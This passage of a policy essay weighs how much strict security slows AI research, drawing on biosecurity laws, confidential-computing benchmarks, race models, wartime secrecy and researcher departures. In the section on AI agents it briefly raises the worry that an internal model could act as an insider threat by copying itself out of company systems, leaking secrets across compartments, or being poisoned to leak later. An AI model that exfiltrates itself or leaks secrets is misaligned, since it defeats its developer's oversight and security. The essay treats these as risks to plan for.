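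|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 35% |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select-agent research had become roughly two to five times as expensive. But *Klebsiella* research also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole change. If anthrax and Ebola research had followed the same trend as *Klebsiella*, they would have produced about 11 papers per million dollars for anthrax and 9 for Ebola after 2002. They actually produced 3 and 6, which is 73% and 34% less. These percentages are a better starting point for estimating the laws' effect than the raw declines, but they still include effects unrelated to security.

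The largest confounder is a surge in funding. According to The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research*, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had $270 million for bioterrorism research in the 2002 fiscal year and between $1.5 billion and $1.75 billion the year after, about six times as much. If funding rises sixfold and the number of papers only doubles, papers per dollar fall by two-thirds, even if no rule delays anyone. That could easily happen, because it takes time to build new laboratories and for new teams to publish. The comparison with *Klebsiella* does not remove this effect, since the new money was meant for bioterrorism research.

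Morse adds that the analysis did not account for the kind of research being funded. Experiments on animals in high-containment laboratories are expensive, so a shift towards them would reduce the number of papers per dollar. He worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helped to enforce the rules, and had co-chaired the committee that designed the original framework. He therefore had some reason to defend the rules, but his objections are sound.

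Strict security can also lower efficiency, measured in papers per dollar, without making any experiment take longer. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that implementing the 2002 rules would cost each of more than 1,500 institutions between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. In a survey from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had used research funds for security upgrades. A richer laboratory could pay for such upgrades and still do the same research, so an AI developer with plenty of money could absorb this expense more easily than the loss of its researchers' time.

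The best evidence on delays comes from interviews. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, one of the study's authors, told Grant that some researchers said the paperwork made their work take twice as long. They had to record the precise volume of a sample even when they moved it between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, said that in 1998 she got clearance for the highest-security laboratory in about a month. By 2010, a newcomer waited six to nine months to enter a lower-security laboratory and begin training for the higher one. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany.

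Researchers who resent paperwork may exaggerate how long it takes, and "twice as long" is an impression. Hensley's waiting times are more specific, and a rise in funding does not readily explain them. But the Army had added its own rules, so the waiting times probably overstate the delay at an ordinary university.

The field grew despite all this. Dias and colleagues found more papers per year, more authors and more collaboration between institutions after 2002, and research did not become concentrated in a few favoured laboratories. The extra money probably explains most of this. Still, the growth shows that a government can impose strict security on a science and get more research from it, if it is willing to pay much more for each result. In a later survey cited by Morse, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

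Two findings were less encouraging. Turnover among authors rose in anthrax and Ebola research, but not in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that many of those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees, so the laws may not have driven them out. American researchers also wrote fewer anthrax papers with foreign colleagues, but only in work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. This is odd because the rules on possession should have affected that work least. Laboratories may have grown cautious about anything connected with anthrax, though the publication record alone can't confirm this.

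Some of the burden came from applying the rules too broadly. For years the same controls covered every select agent, regardless of how dangerous it was, and a government advisory board complained that this made the milder ones difficult to study. A presidential order in 2010 led officials to choose 13 agents for the strictest controls. An AI developer could avoid the same mistake by reserving its heaviest restrictions for its most capable models.

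It is unclear whether an AI developer would lose more or less than these laboratories did. A day's wait matters little to a study of infected animals that lasts for months, but it can double the length of an AI experiment that takes a day. But computers can automatically record who opened which file, whereas the biologists had to log their samples themselves. The biological evidence makes a substantial slowdown credible, but no percentage from it can be applied to AI.

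### Measures that cost little or save time

Some security measures barely slow researchers down. Brundage gives the example of single sign-on, and the hardware security key is another. Employees touch this small device to prove who they are, instead of copying a code from a phone. It also protects them from fake login pages, because it does not work at the wrong web address. Such tools save little time, perhaps a few minutes a week, which would not make up for losing access to a knowledgeable colleague in another compartment.

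Confidential computing, the hardware encryption that Brundage considered unready for full-sized models, is more ambitious. The main processor and the AI chip each work inside a protected area that even the computer's operator cannot read, and the hardware encrypts all data passing between them. Two groups have since measured its effect on performance on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

Processing data inside a protected area barely slows the calculations themselves. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that a B300 chip did the basic arithmetic of AI at 99.8% of its normal speed. But it handled 13–27% fewer user requests, because moving data in and out of the protected area was slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured losses of 30–40% on the B200 with standard software, but only 1–3% after they configured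 it properly.

Most of the improvement came from giving the chip fewer, larger instructions. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one instruction took 3.45 millionths of a second normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. Their test program sent about 181 instructions for each step of a model's output, and each step took 2.41 times as long as usual in confidential mode. When they bundled the instructions, it took 1.04 times as long. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single setting, and cut the time to load a large model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Once engineers find such fixes, every developer can use them.

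Training still has a higher overhead. Asad and Grunseid measured 10–13% on eight chips working together, all of it from encrypting the traffic between chips. They used a single machine, so they did not measure traffic between machines. A leading developer trains on thousands of chips spread over many machines, so its overhead could be higher. Faster chips may also raise the overhead again. Yin and Wang found that the same kind of software slowed by about 10% on a slower Blackwell chip and about 26% on the B300, because the calculations had sped up and the encrypted transfers had not.

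Both pairs of authors work for companies that offer confidential computing, Phala and Confidential.ai, and have an interest in showing that it slows work little. But they published the poor results for standard software, and their explanations for the losses agree. Yin and Wang caution that many of their B300 figures come from single runs. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection would withstand an attack.

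These percentages also measure only computer speed, and researchers can lose more than that. In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables tools that show how long each calculation takes, because the timings could reveal secrets. Engineers who make models faster depend on those tools. They could work on a less sensitive model on unprotected machines, but the results might not carry over to the sensitive one. A few specialists can therefore find their jobs much harder even when a test shows a slowdown of only 2%.

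A developer can make up for the slowdown from confidential computing by buying more chips, if it can get them. This makes confidential computing one of the better examples of a security measure that takes only time and money.

### When AI agents do the research

AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, such as writing code, running an experiment and analysing the results. If they take over much of the research, they will also do much of the waiting and form-filling. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* argues that by the time developers most need strong security, they will have AI that can make demanding measures practical. An agent could write an access request in seconds, keep the kind of records that overwhelmed the anthrax researchers, or check whether a file contains pieces of the weights. Tedious rules also wouldn't make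 it quit. This is a prediction, and no one seems to have measured how much time agents would save.

As research gets faster, human approval can also slow it by a larger percentage. In the earlier example, a two-hour approval slowed an eight-hour experiment by 20%. If agents finish the same experiment in one hour and the approval still takes two, the slowdown rises to 67%. The number of requests also grows. If one researcher runs 50 agents that each need permission twice a day, someone has to answer 100 requests a day.

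A developer could let another AI system answer routine approval requests. If that cut the wait for approval to six minutes, the slowdown for the one-hour experiment would be about 9%. Alternatively, the developer could give the agents broad permissions in advance, so they seldom have to ask. Either way, the researchers wait less, but the developer has to trust the software with decisions that a person used to make.

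There are good reasons to be cautious about using AI models inside a company. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, warns that such a model could itself become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading developers also worry that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might reveal a secret from one compartment to a user in another. The staff also worry that an attacker might tamper with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

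Part of an agent's value is that it can read everything and notice connections that no single person would. But an agent with access to several top compartments has the combined access that level 5 forbids any employee to have, and it can talk to hundreds of people at once. The developer could address this by letting the agent see only what its user may see, but the developer would then lose those connections, as it did when it separated the researchers.

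The ban on outside coding assistants at level 4 should hinder AI developers less than other companies, because they can run their own models inside the secure network. But each new model is both the most useful one for research and the one whose behaviour the developer understands least. Until testing is finished, the developer can either run its agents on an older model and accept slower work, or give the new one access to its code and experiments. The more capable the new model is, the more research the developer loses by waiting, and the more damage the model could do if it gets access early and has a problem that testing would have found.

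## Whether lost research speed compounds in a race

Critics of strict security worry that a developer slowed by it will keep falling further behind even after lifting the rules, until it loses the race. If they are right, the damage from excessive security could be almost as hard to undo as a theft. Whether the delay keeps growing depends on what drives research progress.

### The delay after a temporary slowdown

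In the simplest case, a developer's speed depends only on how advanced its own research already is. Write F for that level and g(F) for the speed at which the developer improves when it gets there:

dF/dt = g(F)

The speed can rise steeply with F, because better models and tools help researchers build the next ones. Now suppose security reduces the speed by a fraction s:

dF/dt = (1 − s) × g(F)

The developer passes through the same levels in the same order, but more slowly. After T months it has made (1 − s)T months' worth of progress, so it is sT months behind. When it lifts the rules, it continues along its original path at its old speed and reaches every later level sT months late. The delay doesn't grow even if progress is accelerating, because the developer gets the same acceleration sT months later.

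If a developer with a six-month lead tightens security for two years while its competitor continues at full speed, a 10% slowdown sets it back 2.4 months and reduces its lead to 3.6 months. A 50% slowdown sets it back twelve months, which leaves it six months behind.

### A fixed delay can mean a widening gap in capability

Some people who say that lost speed compounds may mean that the gap in capability grows, even if the gap in time does not. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving illustrates the difference with cyclists in the Tour de France. Two riders thirty seconds apart on a flat road stay thirty seconds apart on a descent, but if both speed up from 10 to 20 metres per second, the distance between them grows from 300 to 600 metres.

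If capability doubles every h months, a delay of d months lowers the developer's capability by a factor of 2^(d/h). Between 2012 and 2023, algorithms improved at a pace of about one doubling every eight months. If AI takes over most of the research, the doubling time might fall to two months, though that figure is a guess.

| Slowdown for two years | Delay | Position after starting six months ahead | Capability lost if it doubles every eight months | Capability lost if it doubles every two months |
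|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 months | 3.6 months ahead | Factor of 1.23 | Factor of 2.3 |
| 25% | 6 months | Level | Factor of 1.7 | Factor of 8 |
| 50% | 12 months | 6 months behind | Factor of 2.8 | Factor of 64 |

The same reasoning applies to countries. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, if advanced AI makes economic growth faster and faster, an initial economic lead grows over time. This can happen even if the follower stays the same number of months behind.

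Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the period in which AI takes over AI research. Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate the engineering work, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but the second half of the scale takes only about three of them. By the model's equations, a developer that is 2.4 months behind trails by about 0.05 after six months and by about 0.45 when the leader reaches 1, which leaves the follower only a little more than halfway up the scale. The 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these numbers are an illustration, not a forecast.

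It is uncertain whether research will accelerate this much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI has long helped to improve itself in some ways, and that this does not always lead to self-sustaining acceleration. Acceleration sustains itself only if better algorithms strongly improve AI's ability to find still better ones. If they do, a short delay will set a developer back much further in capability than the same delay does today.

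### Better chips and copying can shorten the delay

A developer's research speed also depends on the date, because the number of chips grows over time. In Gan's model, the number of chips doubles every six months, and four times as many chips double the speed of research. Research speed therefore doubles every year, so a month of research lost this year would take half a month to make up next year.

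In the example, this growth means that two years at 90% speed leave the developer about 1.4 months behind instead of 2.4. After another year at full speed, the delay falls to about 0.7 months. A 50% slowdown leaves a delay of 8.1 months, which shrinks to 3.6 months after a year.

But a developer can recover most of its lost time and still lose its lead, because competitors get more chips too. If the competitor has as many chips as the developer, it also catches up, and the developer's six-month lead would shrink to about 1.3 months in two years even without a slowdown. The 10% slowdown is just enough to erase that remaining lead. If the competitor gets each addition to its chips six months after the developer, it would stay six months behind without the slowdown and about 4.6 months behind with it.

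A developer that has fallen behind can also learn from those ahead of it. Gan assumes that this learning closes about a tenth of a follower's gap to the leader each month, on top of the follower's own research. A follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, because it has less to learn as it gets closer. Gan took the six and 12 months from the AI Futures Project's scenario and chose the learning rate to fit them, so neither the 12 months nor the resulting 81% is a measurement.

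This is encouraging for a leader that has over-secured, because its competitor also slows down when there is less to copy. But the margin is smaller between companies with similar resources. A follower with as many chips as the leader needs 4.4 months instead of twelve. If the leader moves more slowly than the follower could with only its own research, the follower overtakes it unless the leader finishes first.

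Followers can learn by reading published papers, hiring people who know the techniques, or training a model on the answers of a better one (distillation). Brundage thinks distillation is hard to prevent without making the product less useful. Publishing and hiring are easier to restrict. If every developer adopts strict security, a developer that has slowed itself down too much will have less to copy when it tries to catch up.

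Automated research might make it even harder for followers to learn from the leader. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* predicted that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. The speed at which earlier followers caught up would then be a poor guide to how quickly a late developer could recover.

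### When falling behind makes a developer slower

The delay grows if being behind slows the developer further. Customers may choose a competitor's better model, which leaves the developer with less revenue for chips and makes it harder to raise money. Talented researchers may also prefer to work for the leader.

Suppose each month of delay lowers research speed by 2% because the developer can afford fewer chips. A delay of 2.4 months then grows by about 0.05 months per month at first, and reaches 3.9 months two years after the developer lifts the security rules. Now suppose each month of delay also raises research speed by 5% because the developer has more of its rivals' work to copy. The delay then shrinks to about 1.2 months over the same two years. Both percentages are invented, but the delay compounds only if having fewer chips slows research more than copying speeds it up.

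The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) finds a similar threshold in a more detailed model of two competing economies. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology, AI use, hardware and sometimes capital. In simulations with thousands of combinations of assumptions, either imitation and other balancing forces wore away the lead, or even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance.

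In this model, a leader can become dominant even without AI that improves itself, by learning from its many users or spending its profits on more hardware. The follower can delay or prevent this if it acts while the gap is small, but the same effort achieves much less later. A developer that suspects its security is excessive therefore has a reason to review it early, before customers and investors move elsewhere.

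The model cannot be used to predict which outcome today's developers should expect, because it compares economies rather than companies and assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. It also measures gaps in technology and use, which can widen even when the follower stays the same number of months behind. In an article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma adds that a follower can match the quality of the leader's models without matching how widely people use them or how much hardware the leader owns.

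### Leads since 2023

America's recent lead over China in AI has behaved more like a fixed delay than a compounding one. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score. In its data from 2023 to late 2025, every model with the highest score was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap stayed between four and 14 months. American companies had far more chips throughout, so if being ahead strongly helped a country get further ahead, the gap should have kept widening.

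The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), found a similar lag in April 2026. It estimated each model's ability from the benchmark tasks the model solved, much as an exam measures a student's ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the lag appeared to be only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because it chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public.

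Other measurements suggest that followers gained ground in 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models that anyone can download with models that companies keep private. On tests of hacking skills, recent downloadable models matched private ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Across a wider range of abilities, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

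In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some people concluded that the United States had lost its lead. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a widely followed ranking of text models. It had also passed the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier only weeks earlier.

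Other tests were less favourable to K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts Moonshot's own published results and finds that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, reports that K3 performed significantly below the most recent leading models in cybersecurity. The size of a lead therefore depends on the ability measured, and a developer may recover its position with customers before it recovers in cybersecurity.

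More recent reports differ on whether China is catching up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who put the average gap over the previous year at 10–15%. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at about 3%, though the Chinese state owns the newspaper. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If Ahmed is right about distillation, copying had helped keep the gap small.

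A percentage gap in test scores doesn't convert directly into months. When progress speeds up, the leader gains more points each month, so the same number of points represents less time. A developer checking whether it has recovered should decide in advance whether points or months matter for its purpose.

### Late entrants and the cost of catching up

Companies often overtake one another. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, scored 150.2. Five days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0, and in December OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored 152.0. The margins of error overlap, so the exact order is uncertain, but no company had a large lead. In June 2026 a model from the Chinese company Z.ai reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents, according to ChinaTechNews.

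With leads this small, a delay of two or three months could drop a developer several places. But the developer would not be far behind the leader, and one successful model could restore its rank.

Late entrants have caught up from much further behind. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, eight years after OpenAI began. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's scale, slightly above the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3 from April. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed a month after Grok 4 and scored 150.0. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that xAI used about eight times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Under the definition of a recoverable cost, xAI's example is therefore evidence of recoverability only for developers that can afford similar spending.

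Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 145.1 with less than 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4. Catching up often takes fewer resources than leading because the follower can see which approaches worked. A developer slowed by excessive security could benefit in the same way, but only up to the level its competitors have already reached.

Z.ai provides evidence both for and against the idea that a higher rank brings a developer more resources. CAISI (2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, though behind the American frontier. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, so a company can get close to the frontier with a small fraction of the leaders' income. But its market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market debut in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, which suggests that success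 brings capital quickly. General enthusiasm for AI shares may explain part of the rise.

Moonshot's annualized revenue also grew quickly, from about $200 million in April 2026 to about $300 million in June, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV relayed. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so the model did not cause that increase.

Investors can weaken the feedback from rank by funding companies that they expect to catch up. A developer that had lost time to unnecessary security could make a credible case to them by explaining the delay and showing that it had removed the cause. That would be harder if competition were limited to a few firms with secure customer bases, but it currently isn't, at least in China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese companies.

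Successful followers are a biased sample, however. Meta had more money than Moonshot or Z.ai, yet it fell back after its disappointing Llama 4 model in 2025 and rebuilt its research around a new laboratory. None of these companies was a leader that had slowed itself down with security. The successful followers are evidence that a company can make up many months, but we can't estimate from them how likely a former leader is to do so.

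### Follow-on research after wartime secrecy

The delay calculation treats research as a single path, but secrecy can also prevent particular lines of work from starting. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examined whether such work returned after the Second World War. From July 1940, the US patent office could suspend an application and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Inventors could not appeal, and the penalties soon included up to two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one in 25 applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

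Officials seldom lifted individual secrecy orders during the war, but they lifted most of them at once on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at year's end, mainly on nuclear energy. Inventions from 1940 had therefore often stayed secret for about five years, but those from mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference to estimate the effect of longer secrecy. He compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical field, because the secret ones were more important than average.

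Long secrecy reduced later work that built on an invention, a result Gross describes as a "lost generation" of follow-on invention. Among companies without contracts from the wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. Most of the difference came from patents filed three or four years after the original. Citations from patents filed after that depended little on how long the invention had been secret.

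So the inventions were not permanently forgotten. But if inventors had made up the lost work, the inventions kept secret longest should have attracted extra citations later, and Gross found only that the difference faded. This resembles the fixed delay in the calculation above, in which research returns to its old speed without making up the lost progress.

Sales seem to have recovered sooner. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for technical terms that first appeared in wartime patents. Terms from secret patents were almost absent in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they were about as common as terms from other patents.

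The companies were slower to return to their old research fields. Those that received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. Gross could not be sure whether they had stopped inventing or just stopped applying for patents. He suggests that changing research direction a second time may have been too expensive. Congress also extended the secrecy powers into peacetime in 1951, so the companies may have been avoiding the continuing risk of secrecy orders.

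Patents listed citations only from 1947, so Gross could not use citations to trace the earliest follow-on work, though he found a similar pattern when he traced new technical words instead. He also could not tell from citations what inventors did with their time, and some may have made equally useful discoveries in other fields.

Wartime secrecy kept inventions from other companies and took away the chance to profit from them, whereas compartmentalisation at an AI developer would keep results from colleagues. The developer would still profit from its own work, so it would have less reason to abandon a field. But losing a generation of experiments inside the company could matter more, because three or four years is far longer than any lead between today's leading developers.

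Gross found no detectable loss of citations for companies that held research contracts with the government. Those companies could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. This may have protected their follow-on work, but unlike other companies, they also had a customer for it. A developer could similarly let researchers request results from another compartment, if it answered while the results were still useful.

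The secrecy also worked. Words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only after the orders ended in 1945. Because the secrecy that led to the lost research also gave real protection, it is hard to say how much of the loss was excessive.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for a 10% slowdown

In Situational Awareness, a series of essays from 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security slows research but argues that the United States should adopt it anyway. He reasons that American developers might work at 90% of their normal speed with strong security, but they would keep what they discover. If they worked at full speed without it, he argues, China would immediately steal everything and leave them with no advantage.

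In the earlier example, two years at 90% speed cut a six-month lead to 3.6 months. Suppose a theft would erase the lead and strict security would certainly prevent it. On average, the developer then keeps a larger lead with strict security if the chance of theft without it is above 40%. If strict security only reduces the chance from 60% to 50%, the average lead is 1.8 months with it and 2.4 months without it. This calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, and including it would favour stronger security.

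Aschenbrenner's assumption of total theft has looked too pessimistic so far. He expected important breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Security at American developers remained far below the level needed to stop a determined state, yet Chinese models were still several months behind American ones on most independent tests in mid-2026. Secrets may have leaked without closing the gap, because a thief also needs chips to use them.

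Aschenbrenner also explains why companies might not adopt the security that the country needs. If one company slows down by 10% for two years and its competitors do not, it loses 2.4 months to them, which could be its entire lead. The company alone bears the burden of its security, while the whole country benefits. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, a situation in which each participant's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off.

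A common rule could solve this problem, but the country would still lose up to 2.4 months to foreign competitors. An excessive rule would also be harder to notice, because companies could not compare their progress with that of a domestic competitor under looser rules.

Aschenbrenner also argues for tightening security early, because he expects the government to demand extreme security eventually and thinks that a sudden change would hurt research more than a gradual one. By the delay formula, a gradual approach that slowed research by 10% for two years would delay it by 2.4 months. A crash programme that halved research speed would delay it by 2 months if it lasted four months, and by 3 months if it lasted six. On these figures, starting early saves time only if the crash programme would last about five months or more. A programme that long seems likely, since he expects the necessary hardware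 and data-centre designs to take years to develop.

This argument can justify some security that looks excessive today. A developer that learns to work inside a secure data centre before any serious attacker tries to enter may lose less research speed to security later. This benefit depends on the developer eventually needing the measures it adopts early.

But the comparison between 90% and zero supports only security that is needed, because it assumes that the slowdown prevents the theft. Over-securing, by definition, adds too little protection to justify the lost speed. Suppose a developer already has measures that reduce its speed by 10% and stop most thieves, and is considering more that would reduce its speed by another 10% and lower the chance of theft by one percentage point. With the added measures, its lead after two years would be 1.2 months instead of 3.6, and its risk of losing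 that lead to theft would be almost the same. Aschenbrenner's argument supports only the first set of measures.

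## Whether researchers leave, and whether they can be replaced

The calculations of delay in a race assume that a developer still has the same researchers when it lifts its security rules. If some have left because of the rules, the developer will be slower than it was before the rules, and will keep falling behind until it replaces them. How much it loses depends on how many people leave, who they are, and how long their successors take to become as useful.

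### Four ways to lose researchers' work

Security rules can cost a developer its researchers' work even if nobody resigns.

| What happens | Example | After the developer lifts the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Staff quit | A researcher who can't publish joins a competitor | He may be settled in the new job |
| Recruits decline | A graduate chooses a university because she wants to discuss her work openly | The developer can recruit next year's graduates, but probably not her |
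| The developer excludes people | Only citizens with a security clearance may join a project | It can readmit those who still work there |
| Staff stay but do less | A researcher avoids a promising topic because it needs special approval | He can return to the topic, if he trusts that the rule is gone |

Resignations are the easiest of these losses to count. A company can also record the offers that candidates refuse, but not the people who never apply. Personnel records also don't show the work that people quietly stop doing. Exclusion takes effect fastest. If a third of a team lacks the required citizenship, the team loses those people on the first day.

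### Why AI developers may be exposed

An AI researcher who dislikes one company's rules can move to a similar job at one of several others. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

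Many of these researchers are also foreign. Brundage thinks leading American developers could not require everyone to hold a security clearance, because too many of the people they depend on are not citizens.

Developers offer high pay, shares that may become very valuable, and access to models and computers that no university can match. When the security researcher Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind in 2025, he considered starting a nonprofit and, briefly, applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could have more influence at a company that trains large models.

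If every developer had the same security rules, researchers would gain little by moving between them. Attrition is therefore mainly a risk for a company or country that tightens its rules alone.

### Condon's resignation in 1943

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, lost a senior scientist over security soon after work began at Los Alamos. Edward Condon, a physicist from the Westinghouse Research Laboratory and deputy to the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, resigned on 26 April 1943. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, wanted the scientists at each site to know only about their own part of the work. Seidel, in *Here's your damned organization chart*, quotes Condon's warning that this compartmentalisation left Oppenheimer doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind" his back.

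According to the biographical article *Edward Condon*, Condon left Los Alamos within six weeks of joining, after Groves objected to Oppenheimer discussing the work with the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Condon wrote that he would be more useful to the war effort at Westinghouse, and also that the security measures would make him depressed and ineffective. If he was right about their effect on him, Los Alamos would have lost much of his work even if he had stayed.

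Oppenheimer never managed to replace him. As Seidel explains, hardly anyone in 1943 had run a large research laboratory. Oppenheimer had to divide the work between scientists who knew little about administration and administrators who knew little about science. David Hawkins, a philosopher who took one of these jobs, thought that leaving so much administration to the scientists made the laboratory more united but less efficient.

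Most of the other scientists stayed, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Richard Feynman and Emilio Segrè, and the laboratory tested a bomb a little over two years later. Their situation is only partly comparable to that of AI researchers, because the country was at war, many of them feared a German bomb, and they could not leave for a competitor doing the same work under looser rules.

They also worked under a milder version of the rules. In May 1943, at Bethe's suggestion, Oppenheimer started a weekly meeting where staff could discuss the laboratory's technical work. Groves considered it a major security hazard but allowed it for the sake of morale and unity, provided nobody discussed work at other laboratories or production schedules. The scientists who stayed therefore accepted secrecy towards outsiders but could still talk fairly freely to each other. An AI developer that barred its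 teams from discussing their work with each other would be asking staff to accept stricter rules than these.

### The missing hard drives of 2000

On 7 May 2000, staff at Los Alamos noticed that two hard drives containing sensitive nuclear information were missing from a vault. The drives turned up behind a photocopier on 16 June. The Secretary of Energy asked former senator Howard Baker and former congressman Lee Hamilton to review the case. Their report, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), concluded that morale and productivity were "devastated" and that the laboratory had already become less able to attract and keep talented people.

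They blamed the combined effect of the hard-drive investigation, a recent fire and the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom the FBI had suspected of spying. Employees described crime-scene tape in their offices and colleagues who had taken second mortgages to pay lawyers. These burdens came from a criminal investigation and were much heavier than those of an ordinary security rule.

But the rules caused trouble too. They changed often, and local managers added their own. Some employees couldn't run programs they needed if the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks, presumably because nobody could leave the computer unattended. Many scientists also objected to the lie-detector tests the government had begun to require. Baker and Hamilton did not try to judge whether the tests were worth the resignations they might cause, and welcomed a separate study of that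 question.

The evidence of departures is weak. One employee said that the laboratory had lost half of its computing-science staff in three years because of the emphasis on punishment. Baker and Hamilton included this among anonymous comments from two meetings and gave no personnel figures to support it. Those three years were also the height of the internet boom, when computer scientists could easily find better-paid jobs. Baker and Hamilton interviewed dozens of people and sent out a questionnaire, but they did not measure the laboratory's output. The staff they met were among those closest to the investigation.

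Their account is more convincing on how fear affects security. One employee recalled that officials had encouraged people to report more security violations, and then "started coming after us" when reports rose. Another no longer dared to talk to the security staff. Baker and Hamilton recommended ending the "zero tolerance" policy so that people could report mistakes without fear of excessive punishment. An AI developer that punishes honest mistakes harshly may likewise lose its staff's goodwill and learn about fewer leaks.

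They warned that a loss of talent could last a long time, because few people understood nuclear weapon design and many of them were retiring. One employee called the nuclear weapons business "a guild system" that takes a long time to build. AI developers recruit from a larger and faster-growing field, although few people have yet trained a leading model.

### Why researchers have left Google DeepMind and Anthropic

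The AI departures most clearly linked to secrecy were over restrictions on publishing. Nolan recounts an April 2025 report in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The company wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from its research, so the policy was partly a way of protecting algorithmic insights. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, several current and former employees complained that they could publish only after a delay or not at all.

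In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) said he left his employer after seven years because it was hard to get papers approved. He studies weaknesses in AI models and believes that researchers should share such findings by default. He said he had managed to publish only by forcing papers through, regardless of the rules. He also objected to papers written like press releases or legal briefs, which suggests that some restrictions protected the company's reputation more than its secrets.

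Anthropic also keeps its training methods secret, but it satisfied Carlini because, as far as he could tell, it treats safety work as research to be shared. He admitted he had received assurances that others might not get. A developer may therefore be able to keep researchers like him by exempting from secrecy work that would not help competitors build better models.

In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) discussed his move from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in September 2025. Yao, a physicist, had joined Anthropic in October 2024. He attributed about 40% of his decision to leave to Anthropic's statements about China, particularly a public announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He couldn't explain the other 60%, because most of it involved internal information. The part he could explain was about the company's language, which a developer can avoid while still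 restricting access to its models.

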